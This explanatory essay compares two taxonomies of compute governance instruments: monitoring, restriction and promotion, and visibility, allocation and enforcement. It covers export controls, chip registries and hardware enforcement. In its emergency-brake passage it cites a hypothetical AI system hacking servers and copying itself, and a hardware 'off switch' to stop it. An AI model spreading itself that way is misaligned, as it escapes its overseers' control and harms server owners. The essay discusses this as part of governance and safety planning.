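# Taxonomies of compute governance instruments: monitoring, restriction and promotion

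## Computing power and why governments can act on it

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how companies, researchers and states develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). In this field, "compute" means both the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors designed or mainly used for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's tensor processing units.

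Governments already act on compute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. The United States and the European Union have each backed chip manufacturing with about $50 billion in subsidies, and both, like Britain, fund public computing clusters for AI. These measures have little in common except that they act on compute, and several authors have tried to classify them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) offers one classification and argues in detail that compute is a good place for governments to intervene.

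### Compute as an input to AI

AI systems have three technical inputs, known in the field as the "AI triad". Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute carries out those procedures. Skilled people matter too, but Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, calls talent a secondary input because it works through the other three. He said this in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

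Developers buy enormous quantities of compute because using more of it has reliably produced better AI systems. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months for thirteen years, a 350-million-fold rise. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report by Meta's Llama team, shows how predictable the return can be. The team first trained small models with modest amounts of computing power, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it to an amount almost four thousand times larger than any in the experiment. The curve put the best model size at 402 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and Meta built a model with 405 billion. A related forecast of the large model's score on a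 test of school science questions was only slightly too low. Such forecasts are less dependable for other skills, some of which improve suddenly, as Sastry and colleagues caution.

Compute is used for training and inference. Training produces a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but the total for all answers can be large. Amazon's cloud business estimated around 2021 that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use for 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate the mass use of chatbots.

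### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Newspapers often confuse the two, but a slow cluster can perform the same total number of operations as a fast one if it runs for longer.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple formula estimates training compute:

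C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter for each token. In the "forward pass", the model makes a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The "backward pass" works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, adding about four FLOP. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, credits the formula to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind, which also checked it by experiment.

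The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of inference compute. Answering needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × N FLOP per token. A model's inference compute therefore matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. A popular service can pass that point, but a model with few users may never come near it.

For example, Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta published.

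Converting the total into training time requires the speed of the chips. NVIDIA gives the H100 a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. No large training run gets near the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. The fraction of the peak achieved, called utilisation, is typically 30 to 50 per cent, according to *Estimation*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI to the methods behind its database of AI models. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each, which it reports as 41 per cent utilisation. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by 400 trillion gives 95 billion chip-seconds, or 26.4 million chip-hours. With 16,384 chips running continuously, that takes 67 days.

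The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because hardware failed, but useful training still took up more than 90 per cent of the time. At exactly 90 per cent, the run would take 75 days and 29.3 million chip-hours. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The estimate is close for a formula with two inputs, and slower stages of the run probably account for some of the remaining gap.

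It is less close when the inputs are unclear. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and by convention only those active parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this convention to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and arrives at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who counted all 400 billion by mistake would get a figure thirty times higher, above that of Llama 3.1 405B. Secrecy is a bigger problem. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to work from second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and it grades such estimates "speculative", meaning the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. A developer can know its training compute quite exactly while everyone else is guessing, which matters for policy because legislators have made training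 compute a trigger for legal duties.

### The four properties

The argument for governing AI through compute is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs to AI, and the trained model, on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
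| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and one could quarrel with individual cells. The overall pattern is harder to dispute.

**Detectability.** Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Meta's 16,384 H100s draw about 11 megawatts, or roughly 22 with Epoch AI's standard allowances for the surrounding servers and cooling. When that many chips pause or restart together, power demand can change instantly by tens of megawatts, which Meta says strains the grid. Facilities of this size need permits and can cost billions of dollars, and most are visible in satellite images. The images don't show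 what work is going on inside, and most large data centres also handle ordinary computing. A determined owner could also build underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip also has a finite capacity, so one user's work displaces another's. Once data and algorithms are published, however, anyone can easily copy them, and the original owner still has them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim adds that a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control.

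**Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent is harder to quantify because the available measures, such as citation counts, are poor. A cloud company can also estimate how much computing a customer used without inspecting the customer's work. Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run, which is why Netflix can rent computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video. According to Heim, the provider knows only how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Multiplying these chip-hours by the chip's speed and a plausible utilisation, as in the calculation above, gives a rough total in FLOP. It does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one.

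### The supply chain

The fourth property, concentration, is easiest to see by following a chip through production. The market shares here are from 2020 to 2023.

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chip design is a separate business, in which Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. Nvidia sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the finer generations of chip, and Samsung had the rest. Packaging then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth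 memory in a single unit. Finished chips go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and most leading AI developers belong to or partner with one of them.

Concentration among suppliers helps a regulator because there are few firms to deal with, and because a buyer who loses one supplier has no one else to buy from. New suppliers are slow to appear.

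Even so, market concentration is a weaker basis for governance than the physical nature of chips. A chip will always have a location and a limited capacity for computation. Only one company makes EUV machines, but Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, accept that such market conditions could change. They note that competition authorities have looked for ways to open these markets, and that a Chinese manufacturer has produced fairly advanced chips for Huawei phones despite the export controls. Some critics argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain.

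Detectability could also decline, because it depends on developers needing thousands of chips in one building. Training would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread it over many sites, or if a given capability came to need much less compute. It therefore helps to identify which property a policy relies on. An export ban works only while the important suppliers are subject to the government that imposes it or to its allies, whereas a data-centre owner can disconnect a customer no matter who made the chips.

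### Instruments and taxonomies

An instrument is a specific rule, programme or technical device through which an authority acts on compute. Examples include an export ban, a duty to report large training runs, a grant of free computing time to universities, and a circuit that reports a chip's location. The authority may be a government, a company, a standard-setting body or an international coalition, all of which Sastry and colleagues count as policymakers. An instrument is distinct from its purpose, since a government might ban chip exports to slow a rival's military, to protect its own industry, or for both reasons.

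A taxonomy sorts instruments into named categories. Legislators can use it to see which kinds of tool a plan leaves out, and researchers to see which proposals are alternatives for the same purpose. It can also settle practical questions, such as which agency should run a programme. Sastry and colleagues knew of no standard taxonomy for compute and developed theirs by trial and error, so readers have good reason to check how coherent any such scheme is.

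A sound classification passes three logical tests: it sorts every item by the same property, its categories do not overlap, and every item fits into one of them. If an official sorted the world's data centres into "large", "American" and "state-owned", the list would fail all three. It mixes size, location and ownership, a large federal facility in Virginia fits every category, and a small private one in Lyon fits none.

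Categories can overlap even when they are based on a single principle. If the official sorted the same buildings by what their customers do, a building that served both a bank and an AI laboratory would belong in two categories. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where at worst someone considers the same instrument twice. It does much more harm in a statute that assigns each category to a different regulator, because two agencies may claim the same instrument, or each may leave it to the other.

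## Sorting by what is done with access: monitor, restrict, promote

The simplest way to classify compute governance instruments is by what an authority does about access to compute. Monitoring means collecting information on who has compute, where it is and how it is used. Restriction means denying access, limiting it or attaching conditions to it. Promotion means giving chosen people or projects more compute than the market would. A duty to report large training runs is monitoring, an export ban is restriction, and free computing time for universities is promotion.

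Lennart Heim set the three side by side in 2023. Other researchers had already proposed policies of each kind, but as separate ideas.

### How the three verbs came together

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that hardware is easier to govern than software or data because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor. He expected governments to restrict access through export controls and trade policy, and to promote it through industrial policy, either by building up a domestic chip industry or by guaranteeing companies and public agencies a reliable supply of computing power. He mentioned monitoring only as a reason why hardware is governable. He also suggested that regulations and industry standards might entrench particular chip designs, which is hard to classify as monitoring, restricting or promoting access.

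Hwang doubted that compute would always be useful to governments. New methods might let machines learn from far fewer examples and so use less computing power. Worry about access to chips could push researchers to look for such methods.

Three years later, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected possible projects from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In the part on compute, Markus Anderljung asked whether governments should set up "compute funds" that give academics or safety researchers preferential access, what monitoring and use restrictions chip and cloud companies could carry out, and how far the United States should control exports of advanced chips to China. His questions cover monitoring, restriction and promotion, but he divided them by fund, supplier and country and did not present the three as a set.

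Heim (2021), in *Compute governance and conclusions*, reported "more of a consensus" about compute than about other parts of AI governance. He wrote that people agreed on the aim of restricting and regulating access for less cautious actors, but not on particular policies. This is thin evidence of a consensus, since it rests on one researcher's early reading and conversations during a project of roughly 300 hours. Heim also guessed that governments would tighten export controls on AI hardware and might legally classify it as a weapon in the coming decades. The United States imposed its first major controls on AI chip exports to China a year later.

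In the same instalment of his series *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim thought that publicly funded AI groups would have to spend much more of their budgets on equipment, as high-energy physicists do, or fall behind. He treated this as a question of research funding and did not connect it with which developers were cautious enough to supply with compute.

By 2023 Heim was presenting the three together. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (April 2023) has consecutive chapters on monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. His *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, last substantially revised that November, describes compute governance as "either monitoring, restricting, or promoting access". AISafety.info's introductory page *What is compute governance?*, which describes the field as of October 2023, credits him with "three main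 strategies" and gives the purposes of each.

The wording varies, which affects what counts as promotion. "Subsidising" implies money, but a government could promote access without paying, for instance by obliging cloud companies to serve hospitals first. AISafety.info's heading is "promoting beneficial usage", which requires someone to judge whether a use is beneficial. The American and European subsidies for chip factories would count as promoting access if they led to more chips, but they fit poorly under beneficial usage because the factories' customers may do anything with the chips.

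### The purposes of each

AISafety.info lists verification, transparency and the identification of high-risk systems as purposes of monitoring. Verification means proving that a claim about compute is true. For example, an official could compare the amount of compute a developer says it used for a model with the chip-hours on the cloud company's bill. Transparency is broader and often lacking. Heim summarises a 2022 article for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, as finding that most countries don't know how much compute they have. Monitoring can identify high-risk systems because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so an unusually large training run deserves a closer look even before anyone tests the model.

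Good monitoring also lets legislators design rules so that a developer's duties grow with the amount of compute it uses. Anderljung and Carlier describe an early, then unpublished version of this idea by the researcher Shahar Avin. Anyone with access to a large amount of compute would have to report what they used it for. False reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Actors with more compute would face more controls.

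AISafety.info's page lists three purposes for restriction: serving as an emergency brake, avoiding diffusion and regulating specific training runs. They operate on very different timescales.

An emergency brake has to work within hours or less. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Rob Wiblin gave the example of an AI system told to hack into as many servers as possible and run more copies of itself on them. Heim replied that shutting down the affected software might not be enough against a sophisticated attacker, so he leaned towards a "big red off switch" for the machines themselves. He admitted that no data-centre company wants one, because these companies compete on how rarely their services stop.

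Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more and more people, takes years. People who can't get enough chips can't train the largest models, so restricting chips limits the number of capable developers, but only for a while. Wiblin pointed out to Heim that training methods keep getting more efficient, so work that once required a supercomputer may eventually run on a home computer. Heim answered that restriction gives governments and large companies time to prepare defences with better systems of their own.

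An authority regulates a specific training run by making access to compute conditional. In Wiblin and Harris's example, a project to train one of the most capable models would get the supercomputer it needs only if it held a licence and followed the industry's best practices. Heim describes the same bargain informally, as offering developers chips in return for careful management.

A supplier can restrict access without any new law, but the restriction is weak if the customer can find another supplier. Anderljung's example is Parler, a social network that Amazon's cloud business dropped in early 2021 after people had used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before it came back with another provider. He suspected that a better-funded company could have returned much sooner, for instance by setting up its own servers, and took this as an argument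 for international coordination.

AISafety.info's two examples of promotion are allotting more compute to safety-conscious actors and sponsoring compute for safety research. If compute helps decide who can build the best models, giving a careful developer more of it makes that developer more likely to build them before a careless one does. Safety researchers also need compute to run the large models they study. GovAI made similar proposals in its 2022 advice to a British government review of computing, which Heim summarises in his list. It recommended giving priority for public compute to research on safety and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and denying access to irresponsible actors.

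Both examples depend on someone's judgement of who is safety-conscious, and AISafety.info offers no test for it. The consensus that Heim reported in 2021 requires the same judgement, since officials would have to identify the "less cautious" actors before restricting them. Rewarding developers with extra compute for a good safety record is also risky, because they can use it to build more powerful systems.

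### The case for the three verbs

The best argument for this classification is that it sorts instruments by actions that outsiders can observe. Governments often have several motives for a measure and don't always disclose them. An export ban is a restriction whatever its motive, so people who disagree about the motive can still agree on the category.

The set also covers access fairly completely, since an authority can reduce someone's access to compute, increase it, or leave it unchanged and monitor it. It leaves out other ways of governing hardware, such as setting the design standards that Hwang had in mind.

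Readers can understand the verbs without training in policy or engineering, and writers still use them to explain more elaborate schemes. Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, organised their 2024 paper around visibility, allocation and enforcement instead. Yet GovAI's summary of that paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, explains visibility as tracking or monitoring compute, and allocation as subsidising or limiting access to it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, uses the same verbs. So does *Compute governance literature review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which covers tracking and monitoring chips, then restricting or subsidising access.

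Finally, promotion has the same standing as control in this taxonomy, although by Heim's account people in the field had agreed mainly on restriction. A legislator who starts by asking how to keep chips away from dangerous people may never ask whether university researchers have enough of them. Sorting instruments into monitoring, restriction and promotion covers both questions, and it includes public computing clusters, a form of promotion that governments already provide and that a list of controls would leave out.

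### Where the scheme falls short

The scheme has no category for enforcement. "Restriction" covers the rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence, but not how an official would discover a breach or what would happen next. In June 2023 Wiblin asked Heim whether it would be practical to stop people from assembling that much compute, and Heim called it an "open question". He suggested starting with voluntary commitments, which seemed feasible because he estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were doing such large training runs. He then wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and cloud companies that could enforce the rules on their customers. To stop developers from moving abroad, the United States could send chips only to countries that would apply the same rules.

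The three verbs classify the registry as monitoring, and cutting off a customer or withholding chips from a country as restriction. These labels are correct, but they don't show that all three measures would serve a single licensing rule. They also don't distinguish a rule from the penalty for breaking it. A cloud company restricts access both when it refuses all customers from a certain country and when it disconnects a customer for lying about a training run, but only the disconnection is a response to a breach.

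A defender of the scheme could reply that enforcement is not a separate act. Lawfare's account gives this view some support, because it describes enforcement as monitoring activity, limiting access or building "guardrails" into hardware. The scheme already covers the first two, and a guardrail that prevents a chip from doing certain work is arguably another restriction. On this view the scheme can accommodate every tool of enforcement, but a legislator using it still couldn't see when a plan full of restrictions has no means of enforcing them.

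The other weakness is that monitoring differs in kind from restriction and promotion. Restriction and promotion change how much compute people have, while monitoring mostly produces information, which matters when somebody acts on it. Monitoring can have some effect alone, since a company that expects an inspection may behave better, but only if it believes someone might act on the findings. Heim himself calls measuring compute "a prerequisite to regulating or allocating" it. In practice, restriction and promotion both require some monitoring, so a government cannot choose either one alone, though the three categories look like separate options.

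Restriction can in turn make monitoring harder, and a government that treats the two categories as independent could miss this effect. Anderljung and Carlier discuss the danger in connection with China, which in 2021 depended on imports for its most advanced chips. Anderljung thought the United States should use this dependence sparingly, at least at first, because much of its value lay in letting the United States and its allies track how China used advanced chips. Harsh export controls would encourage China to build its own chip industry, and outsiders would then see less of its AI work.

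Heim used more categories than the three verbs to organise his own material. His reading list has a section on promoting access through compute funds and another on export controls, and it places monitoring under the wider heading of measuring compute. Other sections cover hardware-enabled mechanisms (features built into a chip or server that report on or limit its use), hardware security, compute providers and international governance. Verification appears twice, once for proving how much compute someone has and once for checking what they do with it. The outline of his 2023 talk *Introduction to compute governance* also lists hardware-enabled mechanisms as a separate topic, as a way to provide assurances.

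By November 2024, AISafety.info had replaced "monitor, restrict, promote" in its explainer with visibility, allocation and enforcement, the three ends it took from Sastry and colleagues. Monitoring became part of visibility. Limiting access for certain countries and funding safety research, previously under restrict and promote respectively, both moved to allocation. Enforcement was new and included chips that check or limit their own use, as well as restrictions imposed through cloud companies. In 2023 the only policies in force that the page named were the American export controls on chips for China, but it now also listed reporting requirements for large training runs in the United States and the European Union. Heim's reading list, which had minor updates in 2024, kept the three verbs and put the paper by Sastry and colleagues at the top of its general readings.

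## Sorting by governing capacity: visibility, allocation, enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group instruments by whether they help an authority with visibility, allocation or enforcement. They call these categories "governance capacities", by analogy with state capacity, the political scientists' term for a government's ability to carry out its policies. A chip registry, for example, belongs under visibility because it lets a government see who holds large amounts of compute.

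### The three capacities

Visibility is the capacity to know who develops and uses AI, and how. Officials need this knowledge to anticipate problems, and courts can't penalise a company for breaking a safety law unless someone discovers the breach. Agreements between countries often depend on each side being able to check that the other is complying.

Allocation is the capacity to change the distribution of AI capabilities among actors and projects by giving compute to some or withholding it from others. A government might use allocation to support work that markets neglect, widen access, or keep compute from people it expects to do harm.

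Enforcement is the capacity to prevent breaches of a rule or respond to them by stopping or punishing those who break it. Sastry and colleagues explain why allocation alone isn't enough. It works only if an authority knows in advance who will use compute well and who will use it badly, and most users do some of both. People the authority refuses may also find another way to get chips.

The paper illustrates each capacity with four possible mechanisms. It doesn't recommend them, and its nineteen authors disagreed considerably about which, if any, would be desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, and GovAI's summary calls it "healthy" to suspect a bias towards developers' interests. The authors didn't formally rate the mechanisms' readiness, but their comments show that some were already in use while others were barely sketched.

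### Mechanisms for visibility

The easiest mechanism is to estimate actors' AI capabilities from public information about their compute. Anyone can do this now, and it gives a rough idea of who could build the most capable models today or in a few years. Sastry and colleagues considered it too coarse to rely on alone.

Required reporting would let a regulator see how much compute developers and cloud customers are using for large training runs. The authors thought that reports could give real assurance only if they were accurate, secure and backed by checks such as external audits. The United States had already introduced a reporting duty in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, but a new executive order revoked that order in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

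A proposed international chip registry would log every transfer of advanced AI chips, so that officials could work out how many each actor has and trace any that go missing. The proposal left open how manufacturers could cheaply give each chip a unique identifier without damaging it.

Privacy-preserving workload monitoring would show what large clusters are doing without exposing their users' secrets. Cloud companies already know how much compute each customer uses, but Sastry and colleagues called many techniques for proving what a chip has done "nascent". They thought such proof could ease rivalry between states. During the Cold War, exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more, and large AI clusters with unknown purposes might cause similar alarm.

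### Mechanisms for allocation

Of the three capacities, governments were using allocation most. Sastry and colleagues describe four ways governments were already acting on compute: investing in domestic computing capacity, subsidising access, controlling exports and requiring reports. The first three change who has compute, and reporting increases visibility.

One mechanism is to advance beneficial AI faster than other AI by giving compute to research in fields such as public health, clean energy or cyberdefence. Governments, charities and companies have begun to do this. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, cite the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, an American programme that offers researchers publicly owned compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that supporting particular technologies may achieve more than broad subsidies,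 and note that extra compute is useful only to people with the skills to use it.

Another option is to redistribute access across and within countries. "Negative redistribution" makes compute harder for chosen countries to obtain, as American export controls were already doing. "Positive redistribution" ensures that chosen countries can obtain it, for instance to reduce the gap between rich and poor countries. The paper predicted that new data centres in poorer countries would take years to make a difference, and suggested that part of the world's existing capacity could be set aside for those countries at a subsidised price in the meantime. Within a country, the same approach would move compute from large technology companies towards universities and start-ups.

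Governments could also change the overall pace of AI progress. They have probably already sped it up by subsidising chip factories. To slow it, they could cap the number of AI chips made each year or create a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them at a rate they considered safe. If a review found that AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might release half of the chips ordered in the past six months and hold the rest for at least another six. No such quota or reserve existed, and the authors left open whether policymakers should be trusted with this much power.

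The last allocation mechanism is a joint AI megaproject, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Member countries would share the cost of a cluster too expensive for any university and for some states. CERN and the International Space Station show that rival countries can cooperate on large scientific projects, but Sastry and colleagues found no widespread agreement on how to govern an AI megaproject.

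### Mechanisms for enforcement

Regulators can enforce AI rules with fines and prosecutions, as they do with other rules. The paper focuses on newer methods that work through the hardware itself or the software that controls it. It calls these methods "highly speculative" and offers them as directions for research.

Limits on chip-to-chip networking would stop buyers from joining chips into clusters large enough to train potentially dangerous models. According to GovAI's summary, suitable chips do not exist, but companies could perhaps develop them.

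Hardware-based remote enforcement would let a regulator confirm that chips are operating legitimately and disable those that are not. It could use existing cryptography, but the authors thought that only an extremely high expected harm might justify it.

Multiparty control would prevent a risky training run from starting until several parties had approved it. The authors compare this to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. They present it as a speculative idea for extreme situations.

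Under digital norm enforcement, cloud companies would cap a customer's compute or supply it only on conditions such as a satisfactory audit. Regulators would set the conditions, because a company that earns money from access has a reason to grant too much of it. The paper's general description, "highly speculative", fits this mechanism poorly, because cloud companies can already suspend customers and Ansari classes their control over access as deployable today. They still lack a set of legal conditions to apply.

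### Where the scheme came from

Sastry and colleagues arrived at the three capacities by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, though they name two influences.

The categories of visibility and enforcement draw partly on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. A community can protect a pasture from overgrazing only if its members notice who is breaking the rules and respond.

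The emphasis on allocation came from differential technological development, the idea that people can reduce danger by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues write in *Differential technology development* that people usually invoke it to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. They think it may be especially useful for emerging technologies such as synthetic biology and AI.

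*Differential technology development* observes that governments have used climate policy to favour low-emission technologies, which can replace more harmful ones. A technology can also reduce risk by making another technology safer or by defending people against it. In AI, a government might give compute to researchers studying how to control advanced models, or to companies building defences against cyberattacks.

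Sastry and colleagues also care about timing because, as training becomes more efficient, dangerous systems may eventually run on ordinary computers that no government could regulate without intruding on everyone's life. They call this "ungovernable" compute. They propose first using the powerful chips that governments can still control to develop defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. If the defences work, governments could require the developers who received subsidised compute to publish them for anyone to use.

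This background helps explain why the pace of AI progress comes under allocation. The paper's main definition of allocation is changing the distribution of capabilities among actors and projects. A production quota reduces the total supply of chips, which doesn't obviously change that distribution. According to the paper, a quota would not help a government choose who gets chips, except perhaps by pricing some buyers out. Elsewhere, the paper defines allocation more loosely as the ability to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". The word "when" makes room for the quota, and it also fits an idea that is mainly about timing.

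### How the capacities map onto monitor, restrict and promote

The table below combines the two general schemes, sorting mechanisms by capacity in the rows and by action on access in the columns. It splits mechanisms that involve more than one kind of action.

| Capacity | Monitoring | Restriction | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public information; required reporting; chip registry; workload monitoring | None | None |
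| Allocation | None | Negative redistribution; slowing AI progress | Compute for beneficial AI; positive redistribution; speeding up AI progress; joint megaproject |
| Enforcement | Remote checks that chips are operating legitimately | Networking limits; remote disabling of chips; multiparty control; cloud companies' limits on customers | None |

Visibility covers nearly the same instruments as monitoring. All promotion is allocation, while some restriction is allocation and some is enforcement. For example, a government is allocating when it refuses chips to a country because of what that country might do with them, and enforcing when it disables chips because their owner broke a rule.

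The empty cells could be filled, but none of the paper's examples fall in them. A regulator could promise extra compute to developers who follow safety rules, which would use promotion for enforcement. Sastry and colleagues mention subsidies as a possible incentive for safe development, but they discuss them under allocation.

GovAI's summary shows the relationship between the schemes more directly, because it pairs each capacity with the actions that support it. Monitoring appears under both visibility and enforcement, and limiting access appears under both allocation and enforcement. These overlaps occur because the capacities are ends rather than types of instrument, and one action can serve several ends. For example, a cloud company's usage records can help officials forecast which developers will soon train larger models and detect when a customer has exceeded a legal limit.

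### What a policymaker gains

Because the scheme sorts instruments by purpose, it shows what a government would gain from each one. Someone who proposes a chip registry must explain what officials would learn from it and why they need to know. The scheme also makes it easier to compare instruments with the same purpose. If a government only wants to know which companies can train the largest models, public estimates or company reports might be enough, without the expense and intrusion of a registry.

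Sorting by governing capacity also separates allocation from enforcement. Allocation steers AI development according to predictions about who will use compute well, while enforcement concerns what people do, or try to do, with the compute they have. Sorting instruments into monitoring, restriction and promotion obscures this difference because every limit on access falls under restriction.

Governments can't reliably monitor how buyers use exported chips, so export controls restrict sales to whole countries and organisations, which also blocks harmless research. GovAI's summary suggests that a country could export chips that have high-bandwidth connections to only a small number of other chips. Buyers could use them for many purposes but would struggle to train the largest models. If such chips worked, this better enforcement would let governments deny access to fewer people. It would also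 offer some protection when allocation fails, because the limit would remain in a chip that a smuggler sold to someone else.

Sorting by capacity also shows that some capacities are more developed than others. In early 2024 governments could already gain some visibility and were spending billions on allocation, but most of the hardware methods for enforcement did not exist. A plan could therefore have strong reporting duties and generous subsidies but rely on ordinary courts to deal with anyone who ignored its rules. Courts may be adequate for dealing with a company that has offices and assets in the country, but they are much less so for a foreign military.

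### One instrument, several homes

Sastry and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Their example, in a footnote, is withholding compute from an actor that has violated a norm, which uses allocation to strengthen enforcement. Visibility supports both allocation and enforcement, since regulators need information to see whether an allocation policy is working and where a breach may have occurred.

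Export controls illustrate the overlap between allocation and enforcement. The paper presents them as negative redistribution, which belongs to allocation, but it also says they are "arguably", at least in part, an example of enforcing rules by withholding compute from likely or past offenders. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a ban may reflect a prediction about how a country will use chips, punish something it has already done, or do both. Classifying a ban by capacity therefore requires knowing the government's reasons, while classifying it by the three verbs does not.

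The allocation category also groups opposite policies together. It includes free compute for a university and a ban on sales to a rival, as well as subsidies that speed up AI progress and quotas that slow it. Knowing that a country has five allocation policies would therefore reveal little about whether it was trying to spread AI or contain it. Sastry and colleagues' distinction between positive and negative redistribution partly solves this problem by, in effect, bringing back promotion and restriction as subdivisions.

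The boundary of enforcement is also unclear. The paper first defines enforcement as the ability to respond to violations, but its later definition includes preventing them. The proposed mechanisms need this wider definition. A networking limit, for example, applies from the day a chip leaves the factory, regardless of the buyer's conduct, much as an export ban applies to everyone in a country. The limit counts as enforcement because it targets a forbidden use of chips, whereas the ban targets their possession. This distinction is workable but easy to miss.

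Sorting instruments by governing capacity works best for checking what a plan enables a government to do, when used alongside the categories of monitoring, restriction and promotion, which show how the government would do it. It would work badly for dividing duties between agencies, because the agencies in charge of allocation and enforcement could both claim export controls.

### How later work changed it

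Writers explaining compute governance to a general audience have mostly kept all three categories. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield presented the scheme in Lawfare six weeks after the original paper, and AISafety.info switched to it later that year. Authors with narrower purposes have used only parts of it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also describes "capacities", but for cloud companies rather than governments. The companies can act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Record keeping supports visibility, and verification is a separate role. Enforcers limit or cut off access for customers who don't comply, so the case that Sastry and colleagues found ambiguous clearly counts as enforcement here. Allocation is not one of the four roles.

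*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways for governments to pause AI development, compares its framework to a tripod whose legs are governance, enforcement and verification. The system may collapse if any of them is missing. "Traceability" mechanisms provide visibility by tracking where compute goes and who uses it, and laws give someone the authority to act on that information. This framework also has no separate category for allocation.

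Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, makes similar changes in sorting 20 hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Several instruments change category as a result. Export controls, which Sastry and colleagues placed mainly under allocation, move to enforcement. Multiparty control moves from enforcement to verification, although its purpose in both papers is to stop a training run that lacks the required approvals. It fits better under enforcement, because it does more than prove a claim about a run.

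Ansari also rates each mechanism on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. A chip registry is near-term. Remote disabling still requires research and development, and Ansari expects many states to object to it even if engineers succeed. Networking limits built into chips and multiparty control are both speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, but they closely match what Sastry and colleagues wrote two years earlier. Enforcement mechanisms that depend on new hardware do not seem much closer to use than they were then.

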